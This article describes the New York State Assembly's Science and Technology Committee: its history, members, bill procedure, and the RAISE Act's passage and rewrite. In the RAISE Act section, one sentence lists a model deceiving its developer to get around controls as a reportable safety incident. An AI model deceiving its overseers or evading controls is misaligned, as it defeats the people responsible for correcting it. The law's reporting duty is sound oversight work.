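# The New York State Assembly Committee on Science and Technology

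## What the committee is and what it covers

The Committee on Science and Technology is a standing committee of the New York State Assembly, one of the two houses of the state's legislature. Standing committees are permanent and consider bills before the full house does. This one dates from January 2021, has nine seats, and is the first to consider many of the Assembly's bills on artificial intelligence, data privacy and cybersecurity. Steven Otis, an Assembly member from Westchester County, just north of New York City, has chaired it from the start.

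Voters elect the Assembly's 150 members every two years, on the same cycle as the other house, the Senate. The current term runs from January 2025 through December 2026. The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor. The Speaker, who presides over the Assembly and leads its majority, then refers the bill to a standing committee. If the committee and then the full Assembly approve the bill, and the Senate passes the identical text, it goes to the governor to sign or veto.

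A signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Sometimes the governor signs only because legislative leaders have agreed to change the text afterwards through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Otis sponsored one such law, on state agencies' use of AI in employment decisions. In City & State's *Working to connect New Yorkers and improve local governance*, an interview from the committee's fifth year, he said that the governor had signed it with chapter amendments. *Legislative Update December 2025* (Otis, 2025) cites the law as both Chapter 674 of 2024 and Chapter 96 of 2025. The text that passed in 2024 may therefore differ from the current law.

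### How the committee began

Before 2021 the Assembly had no full committee on technology, only a Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology led by Clyde Vanel of Queens. The Senate also had only a subcommittee. In City & State's *The state Legislature is waking up to the importance of tech* (2019), Vanel called this "beyond odd" and said even the subcommittee had not existed when he arrived. He blamed an information gap and said some of his colleagues still did not use an ATM.

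The New York State Assembly's *Speaker Heastie Announces Leadership Positions and Committee Chairs for 2020 Legislative Session* (2020) lists Latrice Walker as chair of "Science & Technology" under task forces and legislative commissions. It lists no standing committee by that name. Walker's entry most likely refers to the joint commission described at the end of this section.

Otis told City & State that he had argued for a full committee on science and technology. He got the committee and became its chair. *Speaker Heastie Announces Leadership Positions and Committee Chairs for 2021 Legislative Session* (2021), the Speaker's list of posts as reposted by the lobbying firm Ostroff Associates, marks his committee with an asterisk and the note "Committee to be established". Manatt's *NY Senate and Assembly Announce 2021 Committee Assignments* (2021) dates the assignments to 6 January. On the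 same day, Vivian Cook, who chaired the Assembly's Committee on Committees, introduced the resolution to establish the new committee, and the Assembly adopted it on 11 January.

The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Resolution No. 9* (2021) adds two lines to the table of standing committees in Rule IV of the Assembly's rules, one for a People with Disabilities Committee and one for Science and Technology, each followed by the number nine. It does not state the committees' purpose, list their subjects or name any agencies for them to oversee.

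Vanel's subcommittee may have continued alongside the new body. *Clyde Vanel*, an undated profile from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes him as chair of both the subcommittee and the Banks Committee. Another member chaired the Banks Committee in January 2021, so the profile must be from a later date.

The committee has nine seats. The *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York 2025-2026* (2026) provide for 39 standing committees, and only two are smaller: Ethics and Guidance, with eight members, and Oversight, Analysis and Investigation, with seven. Ways and Means, which reviews bills that cost money, has 35. The Science and Technology committee exists only because it is listed in these rules, which the Assembly adopts and can amend by its own resolution. The Assembly could therefore enlarge, rename or drop the committee without the approval of the Senate or the governor.

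### What counts as its subject

The Committee on Science and Technology has no official list of subjects. Under Rule IV, section 1(d) of the New York State Assembly's Rules, the jurisdiction of every standing committee "shall include, but not be limited to" the matter of the bills and resolutions that the Speaker refers to it.

The Rules do require certain bills to go through a few other committees. A bill that changes a fine or a prison term must go through Codes after another committee approves it, a bill that spends state money must go through Ways and Means, and a proposed amendment to the state constitution must go through Judiciary. No such rule sends AI bills to Science and Technology, so the Speaker can send them to another committee, such as Labor or Consumer Affairs.

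The same section also requires each committee to propose legislation, carry out studies and investigations, and put "substantial efforts" into overseeing the agencies within its jurisdiction. The Rules do not specify which agencies those are. Two likely candidates, based on what Otis told City & State, are the Office of Information Technology Services, which must keep a public inventory of certain AI tools that state agencies use, and the ConnectALL Office, which runs the state's broadband expansion.

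The remaining evidence of what the committee covers in practice comes from its chair's descriptions and from what the Speaker refers to it. In the same interview, Otis named three overlapping areas: cybersecurity, data privacy and artificial intelligence. In a July 2024 newsletter, he also included clean energy and digital equity, which means getting broadband, devices and training to people who lack them (New York State Assembly, 2024). His summary of the committee's work in the December 2025 newsletter kept digital equity but left out clean energy.

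The referrals are more concrete. BillTrack50's *New York Assembly Science and Technology Committee*, a page on a bill-tracking site, showed 24 Assembly bills as of October 2025, all of which the Speaker had referred between 8 January and 9 June of that year. Sorted by their descriptions, they fall out like this:

| Subject | Assembly bills | Matter of the bills |
|---|---|---|
| AI and automated decisions | 14 | Frontier models, training data, labels on synthetic content, liability, government use of AI |
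| Data privacy | 4 | Health information, location data, deletion of social media accounts, general privacy rights |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Purchase of devices by state agencies, login security, critical infrastructure |
| Other | 3 | Advertising of virtual tokens, mobile training facilities, harassment and deepfakes |

Sorting the bills involves some judgment. The harassment bill deals partly with pornographic deepfakes, and counting it as an AI bill would bring the AI total to 15. The page also lists four Senate bills, but each duplicates an Assembly bill already in the table (three on AI, one on health information). The page covers only referrals from the 2025 session, so it omits bills introduced in 2026.

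Even so, the bills match Otis's description well, with 21 of the 24 falling in his three areas. They are unevenly distributed, though. AI alone accounts for more than half of the total, while cybersecurity, which he mentioned first, has three bills. Broadband and clean energy have none. Broadband may be absent because it was handled through the budget. Otis's digital inclusion grant program became part of the state budgets for 2021–22 and 2022–23, according to the New York State Assembly's *Biography* of him, and the governor's budget bills go to Ways and Means.

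### Hearings, reports and site visits

Under the New York State Assembly's Rules, a committee chair may call public hearings during the session on matters before the committee, and must call one if a majority of the members petition for it. Other hearings need the Speaker's consent. Each year, after the state adopts its budget, each chair must hold at least one hearing on how the agencies in the committee's field are running their programs and how the budget has affected them.

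Every hearing that can be linked to the Science and Technology Committee by name was held jointly with other committees. The earliest, on 27 October 2021, covered cryptocurrency mining and was held with the committees on Environmental Conservation and on Energy. Anyone who wished to testify was asked to send in a form, and each speaker was allowed five minutes (New York State Assembly, 2021). Otis's biography on the New York State Assembly website also lists a hearing on electric vehicle charging stations and a 2023 hearing with the Labor Committee on AI in the workplace. It mentions hearings or roundtables on financial technology and on bills to prohibit surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price a given customer sees.

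The pace picked up late in 2025, when the committee had three hearings on its calendar in just over two months:

- On 14 October, with Consumer Affairs and Protection, the subject was data privacy. The New York State Assembly's *Notice of Joint Public Hearing* (2025) gave as background the growing volume of personal data that platforms collect and sell, often without informed consent.
- On 16 December, with Insurance, it was insurers' use of AI to decide whom to cover and at what price. The state's Department of Financial Services had issued guidance to insurers on this in 2024, as the New York State Assembly's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) recounts.
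- On 17 December, with Labor and Governmental Employees, it was the effect of AI on the state's workforce, according to the notice from the New York State Assembly (2025).

The New York State Legislature's *Standing Committee Public Hearing Calendar* (2026), issued on 25 November, lists two more hearings a year later. One, on AI in law enforcement, was due on 30 November with the Committee on Codes. The other, on AI in schools, was due on 1 December with the Committees on Education and on Libraries and Education Technology. Only invited witnesses could speak at all five of these hearings, unlike at the one in 2021.

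This small committee rarely has a topic to itself, because every other field uses the technology it covers. Its work overlaps with that of its partner committees: AI in insurance is also a matter for Insurance, and AI in policing is also a matter for Codes.

It is not clear which of these hearings, if any, was the required hearing after the budget. Other committees often mention the budget in the title, as with the 2021 and 2022 housing hearings in the New York State Assembly's *Public Hearing Notices*. No hearing known to involve Science and Technology has such a title, but the Rules do not require one. The Assembly's lists for 2021 to 2024 also do not name the committees, so a 2024 hearing on consumer protection and AI, listed in the *Public Hearing Notices* for 2023 and 2024, may or may not have involved the committee.

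Every standing committee must send the Speaker a report on its activities, together with its legislative proposals, by 15 December each year. The New York State Assembly's *Annual Reports* page has 32 of these reports for 2024 and 18 for 2023, but none from Science and Technology in either year. The committee may still have written them, since the rule does not mention publication. Six other committees, including Ways and Means, also have no 2024 report on the page. Reports can also be posted months late. The Economic Development Committee's report is dated 15 December 2024 (New York State Assembly, 2024) but seems to have gone online only the following September.

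The site visits are better documented because Otis writes about them in his newsletters. According to his newsletter on the New York State Assembly website, he took the committee to Buffalo in July 2024. The main stop was the University at Buffalo, home of Empire AI, a consortium of seven New York research institutions that the state set up that year to develop AI for public benefit. Professors from the State University of New York (SUNY) presented projects in public health, cybersecurity and help for students with learning barriers. The legislators also met with Microsoft and TechBuffalo to discuss digital skills training and toured the hydroelectric plant near Niagara Falls.

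In the summer of 2025 the committee spent two days in Binghamton. According to Otis, they saw a company that recovers lithium, cobalt and nickel from used batteries, research on battery storage at SUNY Broome, and laboratories at Binghamton University, where the briefings covered AI and the efficiency of data centers. Both trips dealt heavily with energy, which fits Otis's five-part list of 2024 better than it fits the bills. Two legislators from outside the committee, the Assembly's majority leader and a state senator, took part in the Buffalo roundtable.

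### Two bodies with similar names

The Senate has its own standing committee on Internet and Technology. Kristen Gonzalez chairs it, and it had seven members in June 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Internet and Technology* page. It handles bills in the Senate and has no authority over the Assembly's committee, so its approval of 11 bills in February 2026, including a ban on AI chatbots for minors, did not advance any bills in the Assembly. Unlike the Assembly committee, it has a publicly available report for 2025, the New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

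The two chairs do meet to discuss the same issues. A report from the New York State Senate (2026) describes a hearing that Gonzalez led on how AI is changing workplaces, business and government services. Nine other legislators joined, including Otis, who was one of only two from the Assembly.

Unlike the committee, the Legislative Commission on Science and Technology belongs to both houses and exists by statute, under section 83-e of the state's Legislative Law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Legislative Law Section 83-E*, it has ten members. The leaders of the two houses choose three senators and three Assembly members, and the minority leaders choose two more from each house. Its job is to study scientific and technical change and give the legislature early warning of the effects. The examples in the law are radioactive waste, hazardous materials, pesticides and energy, and do not include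 computing. Under the Assembly's Rules, the Speaker refers bills to standing committees, not to the commission. But the chair of any standing committee, including Otis, can ask the commission to review a bill with scientific or technical implications.

It is hard to establish whether the commission is active. Its Assembly chairs have included Linda Rosenthal, who planned to promote science education and biomedical research when she took the post, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Linda B. Rosenthal Named Chair*. The Speaker's 2021 list, which introduced the new standing committee, no longer included a chair for "Science & Technology" among the commissions. The law is still in force. An older copy, the New York State Senate's *Legislative commission on science and technology*, gives 30 June 2026 as the expiry date of section 83-e, and the version updated in May 2026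 changes it to 30 June 2027.

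## The chair and the members

The Speaker, Carl Heastie, appoints the chair and the members of every Assembly committee, including the members from the opposing party, unless the house orders otherwise. He has less freedom over the party balance. Under the New York State Assembly's rules, the majority party's share of a committee must match its share of the whole house, and any fraction of a seat goes to the majority. Democrats began the 2025–2026 term with 103 of the 150 members, so for a committee of nine:

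(103 ÷ 150) × 9 = 6.18

That gives the Democrats seven seats and the Republicans two, instead of the six and three that ordinary rounding would have produced. The rule hurts the minority most on small committees like this one, where Republicans get 22 percent of the seats although they hold 31 percent of the house. On the 35-member Ways and Means Committee, the Democrats' share comes to 24.03 seats, which is rounded up to 25 and leaves the Republicans ten, or 29 percent.

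The Republicans came close to qualifying for a third seat. *NYS Assembly*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the house, shows that vacancies had reduced the Democrats to 101 members at the end of December 2025, and that they were back at 103 on 4 February 2026. With 100 members, the formula would give the Democrats exactly six seats on the committee. The rule does not specify whether the Speaker must recalculate when the numbers change during a term.

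The majority leader and the minority leader also belong to the committee because of their offices, with all the rights of other members except a vote. In January 2025 they were Crystal Peoples-Stokes and Will Barclay, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Directory*.

The rules allow a member to sit on at most six standing committees, or five if the member is a chair. A member with three unexcused absences from a committee's meetings in a calendar year loses at least one committee seat.

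### Who holds the seats

The New York State Assembly's *Standing Committees* page, as it stood in November 2025, names only the chairs. Combined with the Assembly's directory and a listing from a bill-tracking site, FastDemocracy's *Alex Bores*, it confirms two of the nine voting members and the two leaders:

| Name | Party | District | Place on the committee | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
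| Steven Otis | Democratic | 91 | Chair | November 2025 |
| Alex Bores | Democratic | 73 | Member | February 2026 |
| Crystal Peoples-Stokes | Democratic | 141 | Majority leader, no vote | January 2025 |
| Will Barclay | Republican | 120 | Minority leader, no vote | January 2025 |

The three listings do not identify the other seven voting members or the ranking minority member, the senior Republican on the committee, so they cannot confirm that the actual split is seven to two. Committee roll calls would settle both points, since the rules require the Assembly to publish the attendance and votes from each meeting. Members' pages on the Assembly's website also have a section for committee membership.

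The ranking minority member has a few powers that the other Republican lacks. For example, the chair normally has to give 24 hours' notice of late changes to a meeting's agenda, but can skip the notice if the ranking minority member consents.

Photographs of committee trips and lists of bill sponsors don't reliably show who the members are. A photograph from the committee's 2025 trip to Binghamton shows Otis with Clyde Vanel, Donna Lupardo and Didi Barrett, but all three chaired other committees (Banks, Agriculture and Energy), and legislators from outside the committee had joined its Buffalo trip the year before. Any Assembly member can sponsor a bill that comes before the committee.

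### Steven Otis

Ballotpedia's *Steven Otis* lists a law degree, a master's in public administration, and previous work as chief of staff to a state senator and, for twelve years, as mayor of the City of Rye. Otis entered the Assembly in January 2013. In his first four terms, his committee assignment closest to technology was Libraries and Education Technology. That committee is not listed among his assignments after he became chair of Science and Technology in 2021.

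In the Democratic primary of June 2020, about six months before the committee was created, Otis beat Meg Cameron by only 84 votes out of about 11,500. He faced no primary opponent in 2022 or 2024, and in the 2024 general election he defeated the Republican Katie Manger with 66.9 percent of the vote.

In 2025 he left Local Governments and joined Ways and Means. He now has a second vote on his own committee's bills that cost money, though he is one of 35 members on Ways and Means and not its chair.

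In his December newsletter, *Legislative Update*, Otis (2025) devotes separate articles to AI and digital equity but mentions cybersecurity and data privacy only in passing. He writes that New York's legislative focus on AI has been on "transparency, fairness, and quality control of AI use by government". His main example is a bill that would require state bodies to disclose the AI tools they use for consequential decisions.

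Otis writes much less about regulating AI companies. In the newsletter, he gives one sentence to his work on AI issues affecting publishers and broadcasters. He also writes that he spoke on a panel called "Regulating Telecom and AI for the Public Good" with AT&T's president for the Atlantic region, a public policy manager from Google, an aide to the governor and a Westchester County legislator. He calls it a good discussion but does not say what he argued. He says that part of a chair's job is to follow AI policy in other states, in Washington and abroad.

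It is hard to tell from this how strictly he would regulate private developers. The emphasis on government is his own, since several of the bills referred to the committee in 2025 are mostly about what companies do.

Otis says more about digital inclusion. The state's ConnectALL Office was counting on federal money when it invited applications for digital training grants, but in 2025 the Trump administration shut down the federal program and froze its funds. Governor Kathy Hochul then provided $7.4 million of state money so that some of the grants could go ahead. The Trump administration had called such programs discriminatory. Otis says that is mistaken and argues that the growth of AI is leaving the people these programs serve further behind.

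### Alex Bores

Bores represents part of the East Side of Manhattan and has been in the Assembly since January 2023. He has a bachelor's degree from Cornell and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech. According to his Assembly biography, he is the only Democrat elected at any level of government in New York with a computer science degree. That would be hard to verify for every town and village board, but his degree is clearly unusual in Albany.

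Before his election he worked as an engineer, mostly on technology for governments. He helped the federal Justice Department and two Manhattan district attorneys solve violent crimes, and built software for local Covid relief programs that kept the heat and water on for 50,000 families. In his first term he passed a bill to encourage state agencies to consider cloud computing.

When Bores first ran, in 2022, he presented his technical background as a way to improve public services. His answers to a candidate survey that year, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores*, do not mention regulating AI. He later became the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* page also lists his "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act". Both bills suggest that he wants binding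 rules for private companies, whereas Otis's newsletter is mostly about the government's own use of AI.

Most of Bores's influence on AI law comes from sponsoring these bills, not from his committee seat. A sponsor, whether or not he sits on the committee, decides which amendments to accept and can file a request that forces the committee to vote. As a member, Bores has one of nine votes. A bill needs five to leave the committee, so his vote is decisive only when it would be the fifth. The seat also lets him vote on other members' technology bills and join the committee's discussions of them.

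FastDemocracy lists him on six committees, the maximum for a member who is not a chair. One of them is Codes, which gives him a second vote on Science and Technology bills that carry fines or other penalties, much as Otis gets a second vote on those that cost money.

The New York State Assembly's January 2025 timetable listed three of Bores's committees on Tuesday: Science and Technology at 10:30, Codes at 11:00, and Corporations, Authorities and Commissions at 11:30. He could attend all three in full only if the first two each finished within half an hour.

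### The 2026 elections and the next appointments

The terms of all current members end on 1 January 2027. Only those who won a seat in the Assembly election of 3 November 2026 can return to the committee.

Otis can return only if he won re-election in District 91. Ballotpedia's profile of him stops at the 2024 election, so it does not show whether he did. The State Board of Elections' official results would show this for him and the rest of the committee.

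Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, entering the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026. Ballotpedia's profile of him, as it stood in March, showed that he had raised $2.2 million, about ten times what he raised for his 2024 Assembly race. The profile predates the primary, so it gives no result, and it lists no 2026 Assembly campaign. If Congress was the only office he sought, he leaves the committee at the end of the term whether he won or lost.

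Members who win re-election have no right to their old committee seats. The Speaker makes new appointments for each term, most recently in January 2025. City & State's *New year, new committee chairs* (2025) describes leaders in both houses reassigning members to fill vacancies, make room for newcomers and let people move up. Appointments can also change during a term. Billy Jones chaired the Local Governments Committee in January 2025, but by November Michaelle Solages had replaced him.

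Heastie has appointed Otis chair three times in a row and seems likely to do so again if both men return to their posts, though a chair with that much seniority might move to a larger committee. The party split is easier to predict. If the new rules keep the committee at nine seats and use the same formula, Democrats will again hold seven seats if they have 101 to 116 members in the Assembly.

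## How a bill enters and leaves the committee

The committee can vote only on bills that the Speaker has sent it, and normally only when its chair puts them on the agenda. Rule III of the New York State Assembly's 2025–2026 rules covers how a bill reaches the committee and what happens to it on the floor, and Rule IV covers what the committee can do with it. *Assembly Resolution No. 826* amended several other rules in January 2026 but did not change Rule IV, so the committee has had the same procedure for the whole term.

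### Referral and the second year

A member gives a draft bill to the Assembly's Index Clerk. Rule III, section 1(f), requires an accompanying memorandum on the bill's purpose, its cost to the state and local governments, its effect on businesses and any penalties. The Speaker then refers the bill under section 2(a) to any standing committee except Rules, which controls the Assembly's calendar. The section does not limit his choice further or require him to consult the sponsor or the chair.

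Under section 2(d), bills that the Senate has passed also go to an Assembly committee, even if that committee already has an identical Assembly bill. This is why the Science and Technology Committee's 2025 list included four Senate duplicates.

A sponsor can change a bill's text while it is in committee. Legislators call this amending and recommitting. The bill returns to the same committee, and each new print adds a letter to its number, starting with A. The amendment must be relevant to the bill's original purpose.

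Bills carry over from the first year of a term to the second. Under Rule III, section 2(f), a bill that was still in the committee at the end of 2025 returned there automatically in January 2026. A bill that had reached the Rules Committee went back to the committee that had sent it there. A bill that the Assembly had passed, but that had not become law or been vetoed, generally went to third reading, the last stage before a floor vote. For the first couple of weeks of the session, though, its sponsor or the chair of its original committee (Otis, for bills from Science and Technology) could ask for it back.

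A bill still in the committee at the end of the term's second year lapses, and it can return only if a member introduces it again. Members and members-elect have been able to file bills for the 2027 session since 15 November 2026.

### The agenda

Rule IV, section 5(a), allows a committee to consider any bill before it at any time but does not require it to. If the chair never schedules a bill, the bill stays in committee without a vote.

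The chair sets a regular weekly meeting time in consultation with coordinators the Speaker designates. Under section 2(a), a committee with 50 or more bills pending on the first Tuesday of a month must meet at least once that month, except in January. Science and Technology was probably below that threshold in 2025, when BillTrack50 listed 28 bills, including Senate duplicates. Even if the committee had to meet, the chair would choose which bills to take up.

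Under section 2(b), the chair must send the agenda and the bills' memoranda to the members and publish the agenda online by the Thursday of the week before a meeting. Later changes need 24 hours' notice under section 2(c), unless the ranking minority member consents or the governor has issued a message of necessity, a statement that a bill needs an immediate vote.

Section 5(a)(2) also requires that the members and the public have had the final printed text for seven days. A sponsor's amendment produces a new print and restarts the count, which can be a problem in June, near the end of the session. A committee's own amendments do not restart the count, so the next committee can act at once. If a majority of the committee consents, a bill that has not met the seven-day rule can go straight to the Rules Committee.

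### Five votes

A committee reports a bill when it sends it to the full house or to another committee. Under Rule IV, section 2(d), a committee can vote to report a bill only if a majority of all its members are present, and a majority of all appointed members must vote yes. For a committee of nine, both majorities are five. Members cannot vote by proxy, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote, and if only five of the nine attend, any one of them can stop the bill.

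Defeating a bill also takes five votes, so a 4–3 vote in favor neither reports the bill nor defeats it. Vacancies can change the number of votes needed, because the rule counts appointed members. With one empty seat, reporting a bill still takes five votes, but with two it takes four.

The formula for party shares implies that the committee has seven Democrats and two Republicans. If so, the Democrats can report a bill without Republican votes when two of them are absent or opposed, but they need one Republican vote when three are.

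The committee can also vote a bill down or hold it. Under section 6(j), an adverse report kills the bill if the full Assembly agrees to it. The committee must have had the bill for at least ten days before making such a report. If the Assembly disagrees with the report, the bill goes before the house under section 6(g). A vote to hold a bill "for further action and/or study" leaves it in the committee, which can return to it later but usually does not have to. Since section 6 treats a hold as a kind of report, a hold seems to need five votes too.

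Section 8 requires every committee to file end-of-session totals of the bills it reported, defeated and held. Those totals would show how often this committee uses each option.

### Where a reported bill goes next

The next stop depends on what is in the bill and on the date:

| Bill | Next stop | Provision of Rule IV |
|---|---|---|
| Creates or changes a fine, prison term or other penalty | Codes Committee | Section 6(i) |
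| Spends state money, or creates costs for the state or local governments | Ways and Means Committee | Section 6(g) |
| Does neither | Floor calendar, for second reading | Section 6(g) |
| Does neither, in the last weeks of the session | Rules Committee | Section 6(n) |

A bill with both penalties and costs needs a majority in three committees. Codes may review only the penalties and the procedure for imposing them, but Rule IV puts no such limit on Ways and Means. If a bill is not sent to one of these two committees, that committee's chair can claim it with the Speaker's approval. Under section 6(h), the Speaker can also approve sending a bill to another committee whose subject overlaps with the bill's, such as Labor or Insurance.

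Once a bill is on the floor calendar, it moves automatically from second to third reading after one legislative day. The sponsor still controls the bill and can "star" it, which suspends all action.

From the Monday of the week that falls three weeks before the session is scheduled to end, bills that would have gone to second reading go to the Rules Committee instead. The Speaker chairs that committee, which has 31 seats and does not have to give the agenda notice that other committees give. It can put a bill on a special order that allows second and third reading on the same day. But Rule IV sets no deadline for it to act, so a bill that Science and Technology reports in June may pass the Assembly quickly or go no further.

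### Getting past an unwilling committee

If the chair will not schedule a bill, its sponsor can file a request for consideration under Rule IV, section 5(b). Each member can file up to four requests a year, across all committees, by the second Tuesday in April (14 April in 2026). The committee must then schedule the bill by the first Tuesday in May.

This guarantees a vote but not a decision on the merits. Under the section, a failed motion to hold does not satisfy the request, which implies that a successful one does. After that, the committee does not have to reconsider the bill, or consider a near-copy from the same sponsor, for the rest of the term.

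A motion to discharge is stronger, since it takes the bill out of the committee and brings it before the full Assembly. Under Section 7, only the sponsor can make the motion, and only after filing a request for consideration on time and after the committee has had the bill for 60 days. The motion must then spend five legislative days on a special calendar, and the Assembly accepts no more than one such motion a day. Passage requires a majority of all elected members, or 76 votes. From the first Tuesday in May, the motion is out of order unless the members consent unanimously or the Speaker allows it after prior notice.

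In 2026 the first Tuesday in May was 5 May, so a bill that reached the committee after 5 March could not complete its 60 days in time for a discharge motion. The committee also had until 5 May to take up requested bills. It could wait until then to hold a bill, when it was too late to move for discharge. A sponsor who wanted to preserve the chance of discharge therefore had to make the motion before knowing how the committee would vote.

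The Speaker has a much easier route under Rule III, section 2(d), which lets him move a bill to another committee at any time with the consent of the house. This change of reference doesn't need a vote by the committee that loses the bill. It helps the sponsor only if the new committee is friendlier, because that committee still has to report the bill. The Speaker could also use it to take a bill away from a committee that was about to approve it.

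Substitution replaces an Assembly bill with the identical Senate bill so that both houses pass the same one. Under Rule III, section 7(g), the sponsor can move to substitute a Senate bill that is still in committee, and the motion needs only a majority of the members voting. The Senate bill then skips the committee's vote. But the Assembly version must already be on second or third reading, so substitution cannot move either version out of committee if both are still there.

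The Assembly can also suspend its rules under Rule IX, with the votes of a majority of all elected members and a day's notice. The governor can put technology provisions into the budget bills, which go to Ways and Means and don't have to pass through Science and Technology.

### What the chair controls and what the Speaker controls

Otis can delay a bill much more easily than he can pass one. He can keep it off the agenda through the spring, and if the sponsor forces a vote, he needs four other members to hold it. To get a bill to the floor, he also needs the votes of four other members, and often the approval of one or two larger committees. The other members have little influence over the agenda. Rule IV lets a majority of them force a public hearing by petition, but not a vote on a bill.

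The Speaker chooses the committee's members, and at the end of the session he chairs a separate committee that decides which bills reach the floor. During the rest of the year, he also typically has sole discretion over which bills get a floor vote, according to New York Focus' *Plastics Bill Died in Assembly After Blitz By Lobbyists* (2026). The rules do not explicitly give him that power, but he appoints the majority leader, who announces each day's schedule of bills under Rule II.

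The Speaker appoints the committee chairs, so a chair has good reason not to block a bill the Speaker wants. When a bill stalls, the official record doesn't show whether the chair chose to leave it off the agenda or the Speaker asked the chair to do so.

### Criticism and the leadership's reply

Complaints about this balance are much older than the committee. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, called the Legislature "dysfunctional" in 2004 and later wrote that legislative leaders had largely dismissed its findings. In the center's *Coalition Issue Brief* (2007), reform groups wanted ordinary members to be able to force votes on bills over the objections of chairs and leaders. A New York Times editorial, quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Brennan Center* (2009), complained of leaders' "stranglehold on the flow of legislation" and singled out Sheldon Silver,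 then Speaker.

More recent criticism has come mainly from Republicans. In 2022 the Assembly Minority Conference proposed nine rule changes, one of which would have let every member bring one substantial bill to the floor each term. Another was supposed to make a discharge motion available for any bill with 76 sponsors. Read literally, however, *Assembly Resolution No. 849* requires both 76 sponsors and a majority vote, which would have made discharge harder. This was probably a drafting mistake. The resolution lost on 11 May 2022, five days after its introduction, so the wording had no effect. According to the Minority Conference, the majority blocked all nine proposals.

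The two sides argued the point in a floor debate on 17 April 2024 (New York State Assembly, 2024). Robert Smullen, a Republican, had moved to discharge Ways and Means from a bill to improve rural cell phone coverage. Crystal Peoples-Stokes, the majority leader, asked members to vote no. She said that the committee process was the proper way to deal with bills and that the vote was procedural, not a judgment on the bill. Smullen's colleague Andrew Goodell agreed that the vote was procedural, but said that holding a bill in committee was "a very nice and polite way of saying it isn't going anywhere." He said members used to be able to demand a committee vote on all their bills, until the majority cut the number to four. Peoples-Stokes simply repeated her call for a no vote, and the motion failed.

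Routine discharge would make committee review fairly pointless, which supports Peoples-Stokes's position. But she did not answer Goodell's complaint that some bills never get a real review in committee. Republicans were still making that complaint in May 2026. In *Assembly Republicans accuse Democrats of blocking public safety affordability bills* (2026), Ed Ra, who had replaced Will Barclay as minority leader, argued that bills the committees had rejected deserved "an up-or-down vote on the floor."

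Advocates whose bills had Democratic support have also criticized Heastie. New York Focus' *Why Is It So Hard for New York to Pass Climate Bills?* (2025) recounts that after the 2025 session, environmental groups blamed him for the fate of several bills that had passed the Senate, most of which never came to a vote in the Assembly. None of these disputes was about a Science and Technology bill, but the same floor practice applies to the committee's bills.

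Heastie told New York Focus that he does not bring up bills without enough votes from Assembly Democrats, "and maybe a little cushion." If "enough" means the 76 votes needed to pass a bill, 28 of the Assembly's 103 Democrats could keep a technology bill off the floor by opposing it, even if every Republican supported it.

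## What happened to the main AI and technology bills

Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed 99 days after it entered the committee. The Speaker referred it to Science and Technology as A6453 on 5 March 2025. Bores amended it there on 16 May, and the committee reported it to Codes on 29 May. These dates come from *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, the bill's page on the bill-tracking site Open States, which shows no tally for the committee's vote.

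The bill spent 85 of the 99 days in Science and Technology. It then spent 13 days in Codes, which never reported it. Bores amended it again on 9 June, and two days later a change of reference moved it to Ways and Means. On 12 June Ways and Means reported it, the Rules Committee put it on the calendar, and the Assembly substituted the identical Senate bill, S6953-B, and passed it. The Senate had passed that bill earlier that day.

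The two houses passed a different text from the one the Science and Technology Committee had voted on, because of the amendment on 9 June.

### The governor's rewrite of the RAISE Act

The Legislature did not deliver the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States. She signed it ten days later. In her approval memo, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and said that the Legislature had agreed to changes.

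Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. Talks seemed to stall, but legislative leaders eventually got a stronger text than she had proposed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise between Bores and Hochul, who had reportedly threatened a veto. The compromise took much of its wording from the California law and kept several provisions of the bill the Legislature had passed.

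The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendment, requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months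 or on another agreed schedule. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the attorney general can seek the law's main penalties only from the large ones.

The law differs considerably from the bill that first reached the committee, New York State Senate's *A. 6453*:

| Provision | Bill as introduced, March 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
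|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| Harm to people that the rules address | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | Death or serious injury of more than 50 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No equivalent ban |
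| Independent audit | Every year | Not required, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | No equivalent section |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5 percent of the cost of computing | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15 percent of the cost of computing | $3 million |

Some of these changes may predate Hochul's involvement, since Bores amended the bill twice before it passed. The penalties fell sharply. Under the original bill, even the smallest developer covered would have spent $100 million on computing, and so would have faced a maximum penalty above $5 million for a first violation. But the law sets a lower casualty threshold, so it applies to smaller disasters than the original bill did.

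*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, also finds that the resulting New York law closely follows California's, with a few important differences.

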